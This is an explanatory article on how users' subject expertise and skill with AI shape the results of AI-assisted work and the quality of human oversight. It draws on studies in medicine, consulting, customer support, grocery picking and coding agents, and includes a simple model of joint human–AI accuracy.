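# How user expertise affects what AI systems achieve and how well people oversee them

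## Domain expertise, skill with AI, and the two problems they raise

In AI research, user expertise covers both how well people know the subject of a task and how well they can direct the model. Both affect the quality of the work and the chance that somebody notices when it is wrong. Researchers in medicine, education, human–computer interaction and AI safety study these effects, now mostly with large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Their results matter to anyone who must estimate what a model makes possible or approve what it produces.

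*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models performed when given doctors' descriptions of medical cases with how laypeople performed when consulting the same models. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios. When the researchers pasted the full text into GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 adults in the UK, split into four groups, read the scenarios. Three groups consulted one of the models in their own words and named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The fourth, a control group using search engines or their own knowledge, did better. In one scenario, a bleed around the brain, two users sent very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

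Expertise also affects how people respond to the same AI answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students diagnose skin diseases from photographs with the same AI's help. The students deferred noticeably more to its wrong suggestions than the physicians did, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department. Xu's explanation, reported in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that clinicians arrive with a diagnosis in mind and test the AI's reasons against it, while novices use those reasons to form an opinion.

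### Two kinds of skill

Domain expertise means knowledge and practised judgement in the subject of the task, such as virology, law or radiology. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) links it to organised knowledge and the habit of monitoring one's own thinking. AI skill means the ability to get good work out of a model by specifying the task, wording the prompt, supplying tools, iterating, and challenging output that looks wrong. Some studies call this AI fluency. Education researchers more often use the broader term AI literacy, which includes evaluating AI systems critically.

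Domain expertise and skill with AI overlap when the user judges the output. When checking a proof, for example, a user needs AI skill to ask the model to defend a doubtful step, and mathematical knowledge to tell whether the defence holds.

A person with very little domain expertise can still get expert-level work from AI. In April 2026 Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* described how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematics training, used a ChatGPT Pro subscription to obtain a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. heise online's *Creative solution* adds that Price used a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro and did not know which problem he had solved. One prompt is little evidence that Price was highly skilled with AI, but he had enough skill to get the proof, and the mathematics did not come from him.

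The reverse case is common among professionals. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed domain experts helping to write criteria for judging a language model. They often struggled to understand the task because they knew little about AI. A randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, may show something similar. Physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well. The physicians may not have known how to use the model, or they may have seen good answers and disregarded them, which would be a different problem.

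*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) also provides statistical evidence that the ability to solve problems with AI is distinct from the ability to solve them alone. It analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a model. People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it did better with the AI, but not when working alone. The solo ability measured was general reasoning, so the result only partly applies to professional expertise.

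Few studies measure both kinds of skill in the same people. One exception is *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026), in which 85 participants played a homeowner and used GPT-4o to find five ways to cut an energy bill. The researchers sorted them into four groups by knowledge of building energy and by AI literacy. Only one of 20 measures differed between the groups (the rate at which people identified appliances, p = 0.037), and AI literacy drove that difference. The researchers suggest that the model had an equalising effect. The study provides only limited evidence, though, because 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one such result by chance, and the participants rated their own knowledge and literacy.

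Readers often apply findings about domain expertise to skill with AI, or the reverse. Potts and Sudhof (2026) warn against this in *A paradox of AI fluency*. They rate users' AI fluency in about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations but do not measure their expertise in the subject discussed. They also point out that the well-known findings that novices gain most from AI concern experience in the job, not experience with AI.

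### The evaluator's problem and the overseer's problem

A model's performance in a test depends on the methods the tester uses to draw it out. The performance it shows under a given set of methods is called elicited capability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, cites research in which better prompting, tools and similar techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation obtained and the performance better methods would obtain.

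So an evaluator must decide whose skill a test should assume. In the study by Bean and colleagues, 94.9% and 34.5% both describe the same models on the same scenarios. Someone deciding whether a model could help a capable team build a weapon needs something like the higher figure, and the lower one would badly mislead them. The reverse is true for a health service considering whether to offer the model to patients. The AI Security Institute notes that even malicious users vary in their skill at elicitation, in the domain expertise they need to write prompts and assess outputs, and in their computing resources.

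An evaluator may also want to know the model's uplift, which is the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same person, or a similar one, can do without it. Uplift can be zero even when the model gives excellent answers on its own. In the medical trial, it was zero or negative.

The overseer's problem begins once the AI has produced an answer. Oversight means checking an AI system's outputs or actions, with the power to correct or stop them. It can fail through over-reliance (accepting a wrong output) or under-reliance (rejecting a right one), and trained people make both mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI assistant's answer and citations. Physicians switched 64.3% of the time when they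 had been wrong and the assistant was right, and kept their answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and the assistant was wrong. In each kind of disagreement, they made the wrong choice roughly a third of the time.

These were physicians answering questions in their own field. Other overseers may lack the skill to judge the output at all, as Price did with his proof, and people tend to want help most with work they are least able to check. Zewe reports that in the skin-disease experiments, the users who did worst without the AI deferred to it most. Psychologists have long studied related failings in users of automated systems, called automation bias (using an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself) and complacency (checking less than the error rate warrants).

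### A simplified model of joint accuracy

The simplified arithmetic model below uses invented numbers to show how the user's skill and the AI's quality combine.

The AI answers a question correctly with probability a. The user accepts correct answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f. After rejecting an answer, the user works the question out another way and gets it right with probability r. A good overseer has a high s, a low f and a high r.

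When the AI is right, the pair ends up right if the user accepts the answer, or rejects it and recovers. That contributes a times s + (1 − s)r. When the AI is wrong, the user must reject the answer and then find the right one, which contributes (1 − a)(1 − f)r. Together:

joint accuracy = a[s + (1 − s)r] + (1 − a)(1 − f)r

| Case | a | s | f | r | Joint accuracy | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
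| Novice | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Expert | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Same expert, better AI | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

If the AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the novice rejects 45 of the right answers and ends up with a wrong answer on about 31 of them. The novice rejects 20 of the 100 wrong answers but corrects only 6, so the novice's involvement leaves about 25 fewer correct answers. The expert also rejects 45 right answers but ends up with a wrong answer on only 9 of them, and corrects 48 of the AI's wrong answers.

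The better AI gets only 10 of 1,000 answers wrong. The expert corrects about 5 of those but spoils about 10 of the 990 right ones. Even if the expert caught every error (f = 0), joint accuracy would be only 0.988, below the AI's own 0.990. If the expert instead rejected fewer right answers, raising s from 0.95 to 0.99, joint accuracy would reach 0.993, again higher than the AI's.

In general, the user improves on the AI only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones, that is, if (1 − a)(1 − f)r is greater than a(1 − s)(1 − r). This expert improves on the AI only when the AI is right less than about 98% of the time. For the novice, the threshold is about 63%.

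If r is roughly what each person would score unaided, working with the AI raises the novice's score from 0.30 to 0.87 and the expert's from 0.80 to 0.94. The novice gains far more than the expert, even though the novice's oversight does more harm than good.

Real decisions can follow the same pattern. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that their assistant was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answers were wrong in 67 of those 644, mostly because they kept a wrong first answer, and right in 31 of the 92 where the assistant was wrong. Their final accuracy was 82.6%, well above the 70.8% they scored alone but below the 87.5% they would have scored by accepting all of the assistant's answers.

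Much of the older literature fits this picture. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. They distinguish augmentation, where the person with AI beats the person alone, from synergy, where the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. On average they found no synergy. Where the AI was already better than the person, human involvement often lowered performance, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. These results may understate what people could do with practice. A re-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been correct, though most studies did not. In the terms used here, s and f are habits that feedback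 might change.

They might also change for the worse. The third case in the table assumes the expert stays equally vigilant as the AI improves, which is probably optimistic. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which treats the same question formally, reports a "dominance trap" in its seven clinical case studies, where a large advantage for the AI can erode people's corrections of it. But it also finds that synergy can survive some automation bias if people and the AI tend to err on different cases.

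The model also uses the same value of r whether the rejected answer was right or wrong. This cannot hold for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a right answer guarantees a wrong one. On such questions, the expert with the better AI would score about 0.95, which falls much further short of 0.99.

Its largest omission is that the user also shapes the question, so a depends on the user. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) contrasts exam questions, which contain everything needed for one correct answer, with patients' questions, which are often short, use lay vocabulary and lack critical clinical context. Wording alone can also change the answer. Wallace (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right*, gave models identical medical documents and varied only whether the patient's question had a positive or negative slant. Pairs of questions with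 opposite slants drew contradictory conclusions significantly more often than pairs with the same slant.

In the trial by Bean and colleagues one can see the loss at each stage. The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when they had the doctors' text, and in only 66% to 73% of conversations with the public. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message held only part of the relevant information. The rest of the fall, to below 34.5%, came afterwards, when people failed to carry the model's suggestions into their own answers. (Picking them out was not easy, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.)

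The table therefore overstates the novice's joint accuracy, because it gives the novice the same a as the expert. If the novice's a were 0.70 and everything else stayed the same, the novice's joint accuracy would drop from 0.87 to 0.69. About three-quarters of the gap between novice and expert would then arise before either of them had judged an answer.

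## Does AI help narrow the gap between novices and experts?

Controlled studies support two opposing claims about how AI affects the gap between novices and experts. One is that AI narrows the gap because novices gain more from it. The other is that AI widens the gap because experts gain more, since they know what to ask for and can tell good output from bad.

A full test needs both novices and experts, with some of each working with AI and some without. Many studies lack at least one of these four groups. The gap can also shrink because experts get worse. In the simplified model of joint accuracy, suppose the AI were right only 30% of the time and both users trusted it as much as before. The novice's accuracy would rise from 30% to 33%, while the expert's would fall from 80% to 63%. The gap would narrow from 50 points to 30, and the expert's decline would account for 17 of those 20 points.

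### Customer support and consulting

The best-known evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. In late 2020 and early 2021, their firm gradually introduced an assistant built on an early GPT model. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

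The firm did not assign the assistant at random, except in a small pilot, so the researchers compared how agents' work changed once they had it with the work of agents who did not have it yet. The number of issues resolved per hour rose by 15% on average and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. It rose by 36% in the lowest fifth by skill. It did not rise in the highest fifth, where the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as unaided agents with more than six months' experience. People who have just had a bad spell tend to improve anyway, which could produce a similar pattern, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this in the raw data.

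The assistant's design may explain much of why the gap narrowed. Its developer trained it on past conversations, labelled by how they turned out and by whether the agent was a top performer. It therefore passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else and offered the best agents little that was new. It also made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation, which probably spared novices some bad advice. The size of the gains is weak evidence about today's models, but the same mechanism could operate wherever a firm trains a model on its own experts' work.

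AI also narrowed the gap among elite professionals. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. About half the consultants did 18 short tasks on launching a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these kinds of tasks well with simple prompts. Graders gave an average of 4.4 out of 10 to consultants without AI, 5.7 to those with GPT-4, and 5.9 to those who also received a short overview of prompting. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task gained most, but the top half also gained substantially.

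The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, in a business case the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The right answer depended on details in interviews that accompanied a spreadsheet, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. 84.5% of consultants chose correctly without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the prompting overview. The overview seems to have made consultants less accurate, although the difference between the two AI groups was significant only at the 10% level. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-aided recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong.

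The researchers call the boundary between these kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. In the business case, trained professionals did worse with AI on a task most of them could manage alone. All the consultants were working in their own field, so this result does not compare experts with novices. It also comes from a single task chosen to make a 2023 model fail, and a current model might well solve it.

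### Work outside one's own field

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave BCG consultants work that the firm would normally assign to data scientists. In spring 2024, 573 consultants, most with little or no coding experience, began the experiment. About half received GPT-4 and brief training in using it for technical problems. The others were trained to use ordinary resources such as the programming site Stack Overflow. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks: writing Python code to clean and query data, checking statistical analyses, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help but would get the answers wrong on its own. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI.

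Among the 487 participants who submitted both tasks, consultants with ChatGPT beat those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. They still did worse than the data scientists. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, reports that they trailed by an average of 14 points on coding, 12 on statistics and 26 on prediction.

The comparison favors the consultants because the data scientists had no AI. With ChatGPT, the data scientists might have improved just as much, leaving the gap unchanged. A better test of whether AI narrows the gap is to compare the consultants with each other, which the earlier version also does. On the statistics task, consultants already comfortable with coding gained 16 points from ChatGPT, against an average of 20 for all consultants, so the less experienced gained more. On the prediction task, consultants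 of all coding backgrounds did about equally well without AI, but the comfortable coders gained 27 points with it, against an average of 17, so the gap widened. On the coding task, the researchers report that the least experienced gained most, yet the comfortable coders gained 51 points, slightly more than the average.

According to BCG, ChatGPT misled some consultants on the prediction task, though it also introduced them to new modelling techniques. After the experiment, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse than the others at guessing which problems it could solve, because a few hours of mostly successful use had left them overconfident in it.

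The consultants were all some distance from data science. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared people whose jobs were at different distances from the task. The researchers asked 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial trading firm, to plan an investing article for its website by settling the structure, keywords and key points (Fortune, 2026), and then to write it. Twelve were web analysts, who write such articles regularly. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who had never written one but knew roughly what the analysts did. The other 40 were technologists, such as software developers and data scientists, with no background in writing or marketing. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI tool built for the firm.

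The average scores below, out of 5, come from *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026).

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

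In planning, AI cut the technologists' deficit from 0.80 to 0.07. In writing, they scored about 3.4 with or without it. Harvard Business Review reports that many pasted the AI's text into their articles because they could not judge what to keep or change. The marketing specialists knew what a good article looked like and could improve the draft. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

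Measuring only speed would not have revealed the wall, because average writing time across the groups fell from 87 minutes to 22 with AI. The quality scores call for some caution, since only a dozen web analysts were split between working with AI and working without it.

### Grocery shoppers and artists

Novices may be inexperienced, less able, or both, and AI's effect can depend on which. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine studied shoppers who collect customers' orders for Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. Their randomised trial covered nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 stores, according to INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026). The AI tool located products and planned a route through the store. It used machine learning but was not a language model, so shoppers didn't need to know how to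 write prompts.

On average, the tool reduced refunds by 3.83% and improved picking speed by 3.29%. Shoppers who had already completed more batches of orders in the same store than the median shopper saved a little over two minutes per batch. Those below the median took about 23 seconds longer with the tool and had no significant fall in refunds. INFORMS reports that less experienced shoppers also relied on the tool more heavily without consistently doing better.

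Knight, who works for the company behind Instacart, thinks experience helps workers know when to trust the recommendations. Another possibility is that people who know a store can better understand a map of it. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the routing itself helped experienced shoppers more.

When *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* compared shoppers by skill instead of experience, it found that the tool helped lower-skilled shoppers catch up with their more skilled colleagues, though they needed experience to benefit fully. A slow shopper who knew the store well might gain a lot, while a quick newcomer gained nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated skill from experience in the same way in customer support, but found that AI narrowed the gap on both.

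Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) asked in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* whether professional artists are better than other people at using an image generator. They recruited 50 artists and 49 laypeople with similar levels of education and matched them on whether English was their first language. Participants wrote prompts of up to 30 words, first to copy four pictures and then to produce images as different as possible from four others. After each prompt, they chose the best of four versions. Software measured how similar each image was to the original, with 1 meaning identical.

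The artists did slightly better than the laypeople. Their copies were closer to the originals by 0.03, and their creative images were further away by 0.02. They were no better at choosing among the four versions, but these were usually very similar. Prior experience with AI had no reliable effect, which suggests that the artists' advantage came from domain expertise. Everyone used the generator, so the experiment cannot show how much it narrowed the gap, but it seems very unlikely that the laypeople would have come as close drawing by hand.

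An AI model may be able to achieve even the artists' small advantage. When GPT-4o wrote the prompts, it matched the artists at copying and beat their average on the creative task, though artists still made the best individual images.

### Occupation and expertise in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studies ordinary use of a more recent tool, the company's coding agent Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a user's instructions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It had a model read the transcripts and infer each user's occupation, the user's expertise in the task, and whether the session succeeded.

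The strictest measure, verified success, required both a judgement that the user had achieved the goal and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. They may be good at delegating, or they may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

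Expertise in the task made a larger difference:

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% |

The right-hand column gives the range from intermediate to expert, except for verified success in troubled sessions, where the 15% is for experts only. A session counts as troubled if it contains clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. The rows use different standards of success, so comparing a novice's 15% with an expert's 92% would greatly exaggerate the gap. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, with little more between intermediate and expert.

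Anthropic compared sessions involving similar work, of similar estimated value, in the same month. But the data are observational, and a model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user whose session is going smoothly may look more expert than one who is struggling with an error, even if both know the same amount. Some of the correlation between expertise and success may therefore not be causal.

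It is also unclear which kind of skill the ratings measure. Anthropic calls it domain expertise, and gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce. Yet the model rated expertise by how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom, which are also signs of skill at using AI. An experienced Claude Code user with moderate knowledge of a subject might get a higher rating than an expert in that subject who writes vague prompts.

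The similarity between occupations is less vulnerable to this problem, although the model also inferred occupation. Few accountants or lawyers could have written working software without help, but with Claude Code they did nearly as well as software engineers. This suggests that AI narrows the gap considerably, although people outside software may choose easier projects.

### How much work the AI leaves to the user

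One way to reconcile these findings is that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts when they can use its output as is, and widens the gap when they must specify what they want, choose among outputs, or fix them.

Several results fit. GPT-4 gave good answers to simple prompts in the shoe tasks, and the weaker consultants gained most. The technologists at IG did well at planning but badly at writing, where the AI's draft needed editing. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public had to describe the case and choose the right suggestion, and they gained nothing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also cite research on small entrepreneurs in Kenya, who presumably had to adapt an AI's advice to their own businesses. Strong performers benefited from the advice, while weak ones tended to do worse. Customer support fits less well, because agents followed only 38% of the suggestions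 and so constantly had to judge which to use. Perhaps recognising a suitable reply is much easier than writing one.

Two results are harder to explain. ChatGPT could not complete any of the consultants' data science tasks alone, so the more experienced coders should have gained most on all of them. They did on prediction, but the less experienced gained more on statistics. In the grocery trial, shoppers could follow the tool's route exactly as given, so the least experienced should have gained most, but they got slower.

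Whether expertise matters more in troubled Claude Code sessions, the ones that need repair, depends on the measure. The gap in partial success widens in these sessions from about 15 points to about 20. The gap in verified success between novices and experts shrinks from more than 15 percentage points to 11, but grows as a ratio from a little over two to nearly four.

There is also a risk of circularity, because it is easy to decide after seeing the results that the AI's plans at IG were usable as they stood and its articles were not. A fair test would establish what the model can do alone before comparing users. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this, but had no novices on the task where GPT-4 failed. Wiles and colleagues also did this, and their results fit the explanation worst.

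A threshold might explain more of the results. Users may need enough knowledge to do whatever the AI leaves undone, after which further expertise adds little. The marketing specialists at IG had enough knowledge, but the technologists did not. Intermediate users of Claude Code did nearly as well as experts. The BCG consultants already handled data in spreadsheets and had some training with ChatGPT, which may have been enough for the statistics task but not for prediction. On this view, much of the evidence for amplification shows beginners failing to benefit, with little sign that experts gain more than competent users. The grocery shoppers are again an exception, since their gains generally kept rising with experience. Like the simpler account, this one was proposed after the results were known, and none of these studies predicted where the threshold would lie and then tested the prediction.

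If either account is right, the effect of expertise should change as models leave less for users to do. The trials of generative AI described here used models from about 2024 or earlier. In the more recent Claude Code data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. Success rates rose for software workers and everyone else, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same. Anthropic suggests watching whether users' expertise starts to make less difference, which would indicate that models were beginning to provide the judgement that users now have to provide themselves.

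## Skill at getting good work out of a model

Researchers mostly infer people's skill with AI from transcripts of their conversations with models, by looking for habits that ought to improve the results. They have nothing comparable to a payroll record, which shows how long someone has done a job.

### The habits that make up AI skill

Suppose the owner of a café near a university asks a model, "Should I open on Mondays?" The question includes no details about the café, so the model lists general considerations such as wages, passing trade and rest for the staff. The whole list may be true, but it doesn't help the owner decide.

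Now suppose the owner uploads a year of daily takings and explains that the café would open for seven hours with two staff at £13 an hour, and that ingredients cost 35% of takings. The owner asks the model to calculate what a Monday must take to break even, compare that with Tuesdays in term time and in the holidays, and flag any assumption that the data do not support. Wages come to £182 and the café keeps 65p of every pound after ingredients, so a Monday must take £280 to break even. Tuesdays bring in £340 in term time and £190 in the holidays, so the model recommends opening on Mondays in term time only.

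The owner then objects that some Monday customers would otherwise have come on Tuesday. If those customers account for a third of Monday's takings, the break-even point rises to £420, and the model's advice changes to staying closed.

The longer request states a goal and constraints, supplies context, breaks the task into parts and asks for a check. The objection shows two more skills, pushing back and iterating. It also requires knowing the café's customers, so it depends on domain expertise as much as on skill with AI.

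A checklist can remind people to include the missing details, or the model can ask for them. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared raw prompts, prompts improved with a checklist, and prompts that had the model ask clarifying questions, on four types of task. The clarifying-question prompts did better than the raw ones, but less consistently than the checklist prompts, and they usually required extra exchanges.

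Users also have to choose a model. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on how people use Claude, found that paying users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The default was Sonnet, a cheaper class, so many of these users had presumably switched on purpose.

*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how common some of the other habits were in 9,830 conversations from January 2026. Users refined Claude's work over several exchanges in 85.7% of them, a figure that is high partly because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges. Users told Claude how to work with them in only 30% of conversations, for example by asking it to challenge their assumptions. Users who refined the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning.

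When Claude produced something like an app or a document, users gave more direction but did less visible checking. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Perhaps a polished result looks as if it needs no checking. But users may also have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, which would not appear in the transcript.

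### Do experienced users get better results?

For *Learning curves*, Anthropic sampled about a million conversations from February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded. The people who had signed up earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often.

They also brought different work, so Anthropic compared users making the same narrow type of request, such as a financial analysis of a particular company. The gap shrank to about 3 points, or about 4 points with further controls for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

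People may well get better at using Claude with practice, but there are other explanations for experienced users' better results. Early adopters may be more technical. People who got poor results may have given up, and the data include only those who stayed. The controls also miss a good deal, since a banker and a student can both ask for a company valuation. But if experienced users bring harder versions of the same request, the comparison understates the benefit of experience. Following the same people from their first week, including those who later quit, would be a much better test.

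The 4-point gap is modest, even if practice explains all of it. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, the gap between novices and users with more expertise in the task was more than 10 points, although the two reports measure success differently.

### Visible and invisible failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof found that more skilled users ran into failures more often. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025, and a Claude model rated the fluency the user showed in each one at one of four levels. At the highest level, 64% of conversations contained a failure, compared with 24% at the lowest.

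The failures in the most fluent conversations were much more likely to be visible. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls a failure invisible if the user gives no overt sign that something went wrong. Suppose the model leaves out the cost of the café's ingredients and puts the break-even point at £182. The failure is visible if the owner points out the omission, but invisible if the owner thanks the model and opens on Mondays in the holidays, losing about £58 each time on takings of £190. The paper calls this pattern, in which the user accepts a confident wrong answer, "the confidence trap". Another common pattern is "the silent mismatch", where a plausible answer addresses a different goal from the user's.

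An owner who spots the mistake, closes the window and does the sum by hand also leaves no sign in the transcript, so researchers would count the failure as invisible even though the owner noticed it.

The table shows Potts and Sudhof's percentages as outcomes per 100 conversations. Mixed failures have both visible and invisible elements. The bottom row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| Fluency on display | No failure | Visible | Mixed | Invisible |
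|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 36 | 38 | 12 | 14 |
| Lowest | 76 | 3 | 1 | 21 |

Wholly invisible failures were therefore somewhat rarer in the most fluent conversations, although failures overall were far more common. If mixed failures are included, the most fluent conversations did slightly worse, with 26 against 21. They also involved much harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5. These figures come from the 20,969 conversations that remained after Potts and Sudhof excluded about 6,000 that came from a viral template for writing image prompts and from what seems to have been an automated agent in a gaming group.

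The study provides only weak evidence that pushing back leads to success. Fluency and visible failure are both defined partly by whether the user pushes back. Correcting the model raises a user's fluency rating and also makes the failure visible, so much of the difference in visibility follows from the definitions.

The ratings also describe each conversation rather than each person. A skilled user who asks for the capital of Mongolia has little chance to display fluency, so the same person could be rated at the lowest level for that question and at the highest after an hour spent on a difficult bug. This alone could make fluency correlate with difficulty and failure.

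Potts and Sudhof try to separate these factors with a regression that controls for task complexity, subject area, number of turns and number of fluent behaviours. Their coefficients imply that each step up the fluency scale raises the odds of a failure-free conversation by about 12% and roughly doubles the odds that a failure is visible. The 12% is hard to interpret. Conversations often run long because something has gone wrong, so adjusting for length may hide some of the failures that fluent users stayed to fix. But the measure of success also counts a conversation as a failure even if the user catches the error and gets it corrected, which is unfair to fluent users.

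The models in the study are also old; the newest is GPT-4.1-mini. Potts and Sudhof had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the prompts from 2,000 single-prompt WildChat conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were invisible, but this is almost inevitable when no user sees the new answers and can object to them. The experiment doesn't show whether fluent users still meet more failures than others, since people probably ask current models to do harder things.

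### Experiments on teaching AI skill

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by training a randomly chosen group of people and comparing their work with everyone else's. The results so far are mixed. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with BCG consultants, a short overview of prompting slightly improved work on tasks GPT-4 could do, but seemed to make consultants less accurate on the task it got wrong.

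*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious kind of training on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft Copilot. One group learned Copilot's features and basic prompting, while the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and practised refining its answers. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about AI at the company, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses out of 20.

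The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.223). In the thought-partner group 77% got full marks, compared with 62% of the others, but the researchers chose to compare full marks after seeing how many scores were at the maximum. The experiment also had serious practical problems. The thought-partner group worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, and 55% of the thought-partner group submitted nothing, compared with 37% of the others. Depending on who dropped out, the true effect on the share getting full marks could be anywhere from a drop of 10 percentage points to a rise of 31.

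The same experiment provides some evidence against imposing a fixed routine. Earlier in the day, the thought-partner group had been told to meet online in pairs, discuss the plan aloud, and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. They averaged 10.7 out of 22, while pairs who used Copilot however they liked averaged 15.6. Many pairs could not follow the required procedure, some because they never met online.

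*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes two trials that measured what students learned rather than the quality of the work they produced with AI. Among 95 undergraduates studying construction engineering, those given AI and a structured prompting framework scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later unaided test than those given only lecture slides. Students given AI without the framework scored almost the same as the slides-only group. But among 572 students learning some Esperanto, AI with brief written guidance did not improve scores.

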